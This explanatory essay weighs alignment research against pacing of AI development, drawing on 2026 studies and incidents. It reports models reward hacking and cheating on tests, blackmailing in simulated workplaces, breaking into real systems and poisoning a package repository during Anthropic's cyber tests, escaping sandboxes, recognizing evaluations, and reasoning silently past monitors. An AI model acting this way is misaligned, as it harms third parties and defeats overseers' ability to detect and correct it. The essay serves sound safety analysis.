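# Alignment research or timing: what would prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI?

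## The question and the terms it needs

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AI systems that can do nearly all the intellectual work human experts do. Many of the people involved think such systems could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about what would do most to prevent one. Some want more research into making AI do what people intend. Others doubt that the research can finish in time unless companies or governments slow the technology down, and a smaller group works on surviving a failure. These efforts compete for the same money, talent and political attention, so it matters which does most. They also depend on one another, because an extra year helps little unless people use it well, for instance to finish research that would otherwise come too late to help much.

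In this debate, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, or harm on a comparable scale. For example, a company might hand most of its research to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. It would be a catastrophe if the agents copied themselves to computers the company does not own and kept acquiring money and machines, and nobody could shut them down. A pandemic would also count if someone designed it with an AI's help and it killed a large part of humanity. An agent wiping a firm's database would be too small a harm to count.

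Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can fix the program or rewrite the tests. An aligned agent fixes the program even when no one will check.

Governance covers the rules, institutions and agreements that determine who may build which systems and who inspects them. A small example is the autumn 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A treaty limiting the computing power anyone may use to train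 a model would be a larger example.

Timing concerns when AI above a given capability arrives. Pacing means deliberately moderating that timing, and a pause is the extreme case. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for a shared measure of model capability that AI companies could use for pacing. Under his proposal, which Kaplan (2026) also describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would stop at a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

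Damage limitation makes a failure smaller or survivable without making it less likely. A stockpile of respirators, for example, could keep hospitals and power stations staffed during an outbreak of an engineered pathogen, but it would not stop someone from designing the pathogen.

### Two meanings of "main lever"

People who call alignment or timing the main thing may mean that this factor accounts for most of the difference between good and bad outcomes. They may instead mean that a realistic amount of extra effort on it would lower the probability of catastrophe more than the same effort elsewhere.

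An invented case shows how far apart the two can lie. Suppose alignment is either easy or hard, with even odds. Suppose also that developers may or may not get an extra year for safety research before they build the most dangerous systems. The chance of catastrophe is as follows:

| | No extra year | An extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 2% | 1% |
| Alignment is hard | 40% | 25% |

Difficulty affects the risk far more than timing does. Going from the easy row to the hard row adds 38 percentage points of risk without the extra year and 24 with it, while the extra year removes 8 points on average. But nobody can change how difficult the problem is, whereas people can fund research or work for delay. If a given budget, spent on research, took 2 points off both figures in the hard row, it would lower the overall risk by 1 point at even odds between the rows. If the same budget,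 spent on a campaign for a slowdown, raised the chance of getting the extra year from 10% to 30%, it would lower the risk by a fifth of 8 points, or 1.6 points. The campaign would then reduce risk more than research, even though timing explains less of the outcome than difficulty. If the campaign raised the chance of the extra year only to 15%, it would lower the risk by just 0.4 points, and research would be the better use of the budget.

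Only the claim about action helps people decide what to do next. A lever is therefore something people can change that changes the probability of catastrophe, and the main lever is the one where a realistic extra effort changes that probability most. The invented case also assumes that the levers depend on each other. The extra year lowers the probability by 15 percentage points where alignment is hard and by 1 point where it is easy, and in both cases only because researchers use the year.

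### Where people stand

The most optimistic people think ordinary research can solve alignment, with developers finding a failure, fixing it, and applying what they learned to the next model. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a similar argument in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at both OpenAI and Anthropic, has written that the problem is unsolved but increasingly looks solvable.

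Others expect a solution but doubt that it will come in time. Some of the people leading AI development now talk this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of development. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as the reason to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

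Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a schedule is irrelevant. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that governments should halt development everywhere because no existing method comes close to controlling a system much smarter than people, and humanity would not get a second try.

A more practical approach is to expect failures and try to contain them. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, assume that a model may be working against its developers and ask which checks would still stop it from doing harm. They call this AI control. Anthropic already runs broadly similar checks. According to a Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company screens every action its internal research agents take, and in August 2026 it blocked about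 one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

Finally, some people think delay itself does too much harm, since advanced AI might cure diseases that kill people every day. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI at all will cause deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes the risk of catastrophe far more seriously, has modeled how waiting harms people now alive.

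These camps overlap. A person can work on alignment in the morning, expect it to fail, and sign a letter asking for more time.

### Why speed became a practical question

Measurements that METR, OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it hard to assume that dangerous AI systems are thirty years away, although each covers something narrower than overall AI progress. If the systems were that far off, hardly anyone would need a view on timing.

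METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have an AI model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the model's success rate to how long each task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself takes. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In the original data, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, slightly more than tripling each year (METR, 2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's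 new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

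A bigger doubt is whether the horizon applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sides of the comparison use the 80% rate, so the stricter standard cannot explain the gap. Messier tasks probably explain much of it. METR's newer tests support this explanation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations that METR staff did not find useful in any case, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon is best treated as a measure of speed on work that a machine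 can mark, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can take over any three-day office job.

OpenAI's figures concern an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The average over text it has not seen before is its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. OpenAI published this number for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms,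 as is usual, the typical probability that models assign to the correct token now grows by about 17% a year, up from about 2%.

The break may reflect a backlog of research and computing power arriving all at once, since OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, according to a forum comment by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. If so, the steep stretch should level off. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the researcher Toby Ord's worry that the shape is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to Lorica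 (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Progress could therefore continue while the loss curve was flat, and the recent plunge does not mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

Anthropic's figures bear most directly on whether AI will speed up its own development. The company rated its research work using a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), which also describes the method. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and had full autonomy on none of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work logs, Slack messages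 and other documents. Claude then studied how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels. Because the model was grading its own contribution, the results are weak evidence for an exact percentage but better evidence for a steep rise, provided the grader's bias stayed the same.

AI could do a large share of the work without speeding it up much, because the steps people still do may limit the overall pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR investigated the speed-up directly and concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence, and METR says most of it allowed several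 interpretations. Even a 1.3-fold speed-up would shorten the time that safety researchers have.

Whether they could use more time depends partly on resources. KSL reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic spent on AI research in one week of July went to safety. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

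### Takeoff period and lead time

The takeoff period is the time between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. When it starts, AI can do much of the work of building its successors, and by the time it ends, people can no longer count on understanding what those successors do. Estimates of when it begins rest on short trends. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. That projection extends more than a year ahead from a few months of self-graded data, and research is a broader job than software engineering. The length of the takeoff period matters as much as its start. If progress that once took two years takes one, people have half the time for every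 safety method that depends on them reading, testing and arguing.

Lead time is how long a leading developer or country can delay before a rival catches up. A company four months ahead can delay for four months, but after that a rival can build what the company held back. The same lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, a four-month lead gives the leader a horizon about 1.5 times as long as its rival's, and if they double every 3.6 months, more than twice as long. A delay longer than the lead time requires rivals to slow down too, and proposals such as the Pacing the Frontier letter and the AI 2040 plan try to bring that about.

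## What alignment research has achieved, and whether it carries over to smarter systems

How much extra time alignment research needs depends on how well it already works. The optimists' case, that developers can keep finding failures and fixing them, has four steps:

1. Training already makes models behave acceptably most of the time.
2. Alignment methods improve as models do.
3. When a model misbehaves, the damage is small enough for people to survive it and learn from it.
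4. Developers can therefore fix each generation of models before they build the next.

If developers can keep aligning each generation of AI before the next arrives, they will only ever have to align a system somewhat more capable than one they already understand, rather than a superhuman system from scratch. The evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging about how current systems behave and how methods are improving, but less encouraging about whether developers find each problem before the next generation arrives.

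### How current models behave

Some people who worry a great deal about future systems still think well of today's. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger (evhub), an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be well aligned, despite some known problems. He said he would probably even prefer what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection to what a typical person would want.

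It is easier to measure how often a model cheats than what it would want on reflection. Reward hacking means passing a task's check without properly doing the task, as when a coding agent rewrites its tests. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

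The rates below for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same tests.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
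| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The models that cheat least are also among the most capable, so cheating does not have to rise with ability. But OpenAI's success does not help a company that runs its business on Gemini 3.8 Flash. And even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, agents doing 10,000 comparable tasks a day would cheat 80 times a day.

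Models cheat more when the temptation is stronger. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, all but one model cheated at least once, for example by looking up published solutions. Explicitly banning cheating and warning that it meant failure cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after such instructions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every frontier model it put through its own cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The Decoder reports that the institute warned that even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, it would matter more as models improve, because a more capable model can cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm.

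### Training that carries over and training that does not

A model may do well on a test because training changed how it acts in general, or because it learned how to act in situations like the test. The best evidence on which explanation is right concerns a failure that Anthropic publicized in 2025. Its researchers put models in fictional workplaces where blackmail or sabotage would help the models reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in up to 96% of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that test.

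In *Teaching Claude Why*, the technical report behind the post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training was conversations, but in the test the model had to act on its own with software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. The model behaved worse when the test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

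They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and tested them in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model took the harmful action in an average of 22% of runs. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI meets a similar temptation and resists lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%.

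Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces the dilemma and asks for advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, even though the AI in these conversations never has to act. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader audit of its behavior, which training on test-like scenarios hardly improved. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it removes the visible symptom and leaves most of the problem.

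Training on general material about good behavior also carried over to other situations. The researchers trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone it.

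This work also supports the claim that methods improve as models do. Claude drafted the advice conversations and then rewrote its own answers to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs instead of about 1%. A better model should be better at this rewriting, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude can already do some of the research. But an AI can also pass on its blind spots. When the researchers used an existing AI grader to select good transcripts, the training worked even less well than with a simple filter. They suspect that the grader, like Claude at the time, misjudged what counted as good behavior in that setting.

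Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized models, and they do not claim that their methods prevent reward hacking. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many kinds of data to find some that transferred. They found transfer between dilemmas in which a person can recognize a good answer. That result is little evidence about whether training would transfer to work so advanced that nobody can tell whether the answer is good.

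### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional company's computer. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, putting a malicious package into the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a real database. The repository removed the package within an hour.

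The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether it could have recognized real systems, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1% during the incident. Anthropic also reran the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message explicitly stated that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

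A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the next action, and 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns since. The model could evidently understand and obey the rule, but it became less likely to obey it as it continued with its plan. Anthropic calls the two failings biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

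An optimist can point out that the damage was limited and that later models improved. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduces biased reasoning, although it never found the original cause.

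The timing is less reassuring, because Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons would nearly quadruple in those seven months. The diagnosis also took time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which first disclosed the problem, treated the incidents as closer to operational mistakes, largely because the company accepted what the models had written about being in a simulation. The company withdrew that interpretation six weeks later.

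A configuration error does not explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

So far, agents' failures outside the laboratory have mostly been small. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated 41% of them as doing no real damage and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post when an agent deletes a database than when it works normally, so the figures don't measure how often agents fail. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*,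 a log of more closely examined cases, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. The agent did not effectively disable monitors or erase the evidence in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 if people had used it.

### The argument that there is only one trial

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not depend on today's models behaving badly. Until an AI could overpower humanity, they argue, developers can run as many tests as they like, and a failure loses money or, at worst, kills some people. After that point, a failure may leave nobody able to correct anything. Nobody can observe how a system capable of taking over behaves until one exists, and people cannot treat that first one as a trial run. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test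 for years on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

The argument depends on the system behaving differently once it gains that power. This might happen if the AI wants something its developers would not allow. It would then have a reason to behave well while they could shut it down, and would lose that reason once they couldn't. The developers could therefore learn almost nothing from its good behavior up to that point.

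A system with no hidden plan could also surprise its developers. Mythos 5 passed its audits before release, but Anthropic had never tested it on a cybersecurity exercise that seemed simulated in some ways and real in others, and that had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. A system that could take over would face many choices no earlier system had faced, and some of its training would probably not cover them, just as Claude's conversational training did not cover acting with tools.

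The natural response for developers is to simulate the opportunity. For example, they can put a model in a fictional situation where it seems able to seize control of a company's computers, and see what it does. This gives them the trial that Yudkowsky and Soares think they cannot have, but only if the model takes the simulation to be real. Developers also need some way to see why the model acted as it did.

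### Tests that models recognize

Models were already fairly good at recognizing tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that recognizes a test can behave well just for the test, even if nothing in its training encouraged deception.

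A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported the finding.

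The effect can make a model look more or less dangerous in tests than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude read the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. If so, the 96% overstated how often Opus 4 would have blackmailed a real engineer. For the same reason, a score of zero from a later model may overstate how safe it is. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. Mythos 5 did so in the break-ins and caused harm that it might otherwise have avoided. Teaching models to behave well whenever they suspect a test would not have helped, because Mythos 5 said all along that it was in one.

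Anthropic describes building tests that show how an AI will behave in actual use as an open research problem. It gives this as one reason for supporting a slower, coordinated pace of development.

### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which lets people or other AIs check it for signs of trouble. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning is some of the most useful evidence, but it helps only if the model does its important reasoning in writing.

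Models now depend less on writing out their reasoning. AISI measured how hard a math problem a model could solve without writing any working. The best of the earlier models could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Forty minutes is long enough to work out a simple plan, although skill at competition math may not carry over to planning. AISI also found that recent models, when told to, can better control what their reasoning shows and more often get past monitors that see only their actions. The paper behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had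 expected.

Developers see the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If OpenAI's pretraining loss keeps falling as sharply as it has recently, developers may lose much of the safety value of written reasoning sooner than they planned for.

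Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could make up for part of the loss. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how a model works, but Lindsey writes that it now favors research likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activations into text, but its team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defense. They can produce plausible descriptions of thoughts the model never had. An investigator can check a suspicious description by other means, but there is less time for that when a monitor must stop an action within seconds.

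### Safeguards that fail together

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) starts from the position that alignment is unsolved, which makes oversight more important. Developers therefore combine imperfect safeguards. They train the model to behave well, test it before release, and monitor it in use, hoping that one safeguard will catch what another misses.

How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons. Suppose three safeguards each miss a dangerous action 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If their failures are fully correlated, anything that gets past one gets past all three, so the combined failure rate is still 10% and the two extra safeguards add nothing.

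Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between. Let *c* be the probability of a shared cause that defeats every safeguard at once. If each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, then it fails for its own separate reasons with probability *q* = (0.1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) when the shared cause is absent. All *n* safeguards fail together with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ. With a 2% chance of a shared cause, the results are:

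| | Three safeguards | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 2% chance of a shared cause | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| Fully correlated failures | 10% | 10% |

A small chance that three safeguards share a cause of failure makes them about 20 times as likely to all fail as they would be if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard barely reduces this risk, but halving the chance of the shared cause would roughly halve it.

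The Mythos 5 incident is a real example. Anthropic later ran the record of it through new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed it because the reasoning led them, too, to conclude that the environment was simulated. One false belief would have defeated both the model's training and the monitors meant to back it up. Other layers did not share this weakness. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior, and the cybersecurity filters that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents the company studied in depth.

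Having AI agents check one another also creates shared causes of failure. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was blank. A company that uses a thousand copies of a model to inspect the work of another thousand copies of the same model should therefore not count on the inspectors' judgments being independent.

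Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined the problem more generally in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They compared seven alignment techniques by which of seven failure modes, or conditions under which a technique might not provide safety, threaten each one. The more failure modes the techniques share, the less protection combining them adds. Their analysis is conceptual and gives no probabilities to put into the formula above, but it suggests that a modest new method with different weaknesses can be worth more than a better version of an old one. For instance, training on people's ratings and training on an AI's ratings are both vulnerable to a model that behaves well only to earn good ratings, but a method that inspects the model's internals might still detect this.

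The 10% in the example applies only if failures are accidental. The risk would be higher with a model that is actively working against its developers, because it could wait until several safeguards are weak at once.

### Why some researchers still expect success

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, takes the one-trial problem seriously but thinks developers may get useful practice before it arises. In *High-Level Hopes for AI Alignment* (2022), he suggests that early systems with roughly human-level abilities could do valuable research, including on alignment, without being able to defeat everyone else combined. Developers might keep them safe by reading their internals, by limiting them to narrow tasks with short time frames, or by having AI systems check one another. These measures would not have to work on a vastly superhuman system, only long enough for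 people and AIs to develop something better.

The evidence since then is mixed. Researchers can now read some of what goes on inside a model, which was much harder in 2022. AI systems catch other systems' misbehavior, but Vaid's results and the monitors that Mythos 5 would have persuaded show how these systems can fail together. Efforts to keep AI limited have fared worst, since developers now sell agents that work for hours on their own and use them in their own research. Developers could restrict those agents again but would lose some of the speed that makes the agents valuable.

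Another reply is that models have turned out better than people feared. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that was told to make people smile and did it by paralyzing their faces into permanent grins. Today's models can recognize that nobody wants this. Training on human writing seems to have made them good at inferring what people intend, which many people once expected to be among the hardest parts of alignment.

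Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a highly intelligent AI was always going to understand what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. The break-ins offer some evidence for both sides. Mythos 5 knew the rule and usually obeyed it when freshly reminded, so its training had achieved more than understanding. But a few turns after the reminder, it obeyed less than half the time.

How much today's good behavior should raise confidence that alignment is easy depends on how likely that behavior would be if alignment were hard. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that models would have a 90% chance of behaving this well if it is easy and a 60% chance if it is hard. Seeing them behave this well should raise the probability of "easy" from 50% to 60%. But someone who thinks a badly aligned model would behave just as well until it could win should stay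 at 50%. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is about how likely good behavior would be if alignment were hard, and more tests of the same kind will not settle it. Results from models that do not know they are being tested would help, as would tools that show why a model behaved well.

Hubinger thinks well of current models but is seriously worried about later ones, which he expects to pose problems that today's barely raise, such as how to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors. Karnofsky's hopes offer a way to prepare for those problems if roughly human-level systems stay at that level for a while. A flaw that takes seven months to discover leaves time for a repair and a second attempt if that period lasts two years, but if it lasts four months, developers will be building the next system before they know what was wrong with the last one.

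## Using AI systems to finish the alignment work

Four months is a short time for people to find the cause of a flaw and repair it, but AI systems may do much of the repair. If AI let alignment researchers work ten times as fast, a four-month delay would produce as much research as 40 months at the old pace. If AI made them only 30% faster, the same delay would produce about five months' worth. Supporters of research and supporters of delay therefore both need to know how much alignment work AI can do. If AI systems are good researchers, a short delay might be enough to finish the alignment work. Otherwise, only a delay of years would make much difference.

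The speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work people still have to do. Suppose AI does 80% of the work a hundred times as fast and people do the other 20% at their usual speed. Research overall then goes only 4.8 times as fast, so four months produce as much as 19 months would at the usual speed. If people have to do half of the work, four months produce as much as eight.

AI companies are counting on AI to greatly speed up alignment research. In its introduction to an October 2025 interview with METR's Ajeya Cotra, 80,000 Hours described using AI to make AI safe as the plan of every major AI company. Cotra thinks the time between AI automating AI research and uncontrollably powerful AI could be a year or less. In that time, companies would have to move enormous amounts of AI labor from making AI smarter to making it safe, and none had committed to moving a specific share. *What's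 the short timeline plan?*, a post by a researcher at the safety organization Apollo Research, describes the ambition of using AI to compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one year.

### How the handoff would work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan before criticizing it:

1. Developers build agents that can write code, run alignment experiments and design tests. They confirm that the agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
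2. People and agents work out how to align a slightly more capable model. They combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming.
3. If the assessment is good enough, the new model joins the workforce and helps to assess its own successor. People delegate more of the research with each generation.
4. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people hand over primary responsibility for the research.

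The last step is the handoff, and a rough alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI 2040 plan defines a minimum capability for it. AI reaches this level when its general abilities would be enough for a handoff to work if it were also aligned well enough. At the least, it must be able to automate both AI research and continuing technical safety work. A model at this level can still be far too untrustworthy to take over. The roadmap would therefore normally have the leading company stop adding general capability at this point and use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy and good at safety work.

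After the handoff, AI would do virtually all the work of developing its successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. The roadmap advises against delaying the handoff much longer than necessary, because AI that can do all of this will probably do it much faster than people can.

The AI that takes over the alignment work only has to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors better than itself in these respects. The roadmap calls the range of systems that meet this condition the "basin of good deference". For example, an AI that sometimes overstates its results could train this habit out of its successors if it wants them to be more honest. If it doesn't, it could pass the habit on or make it worse.

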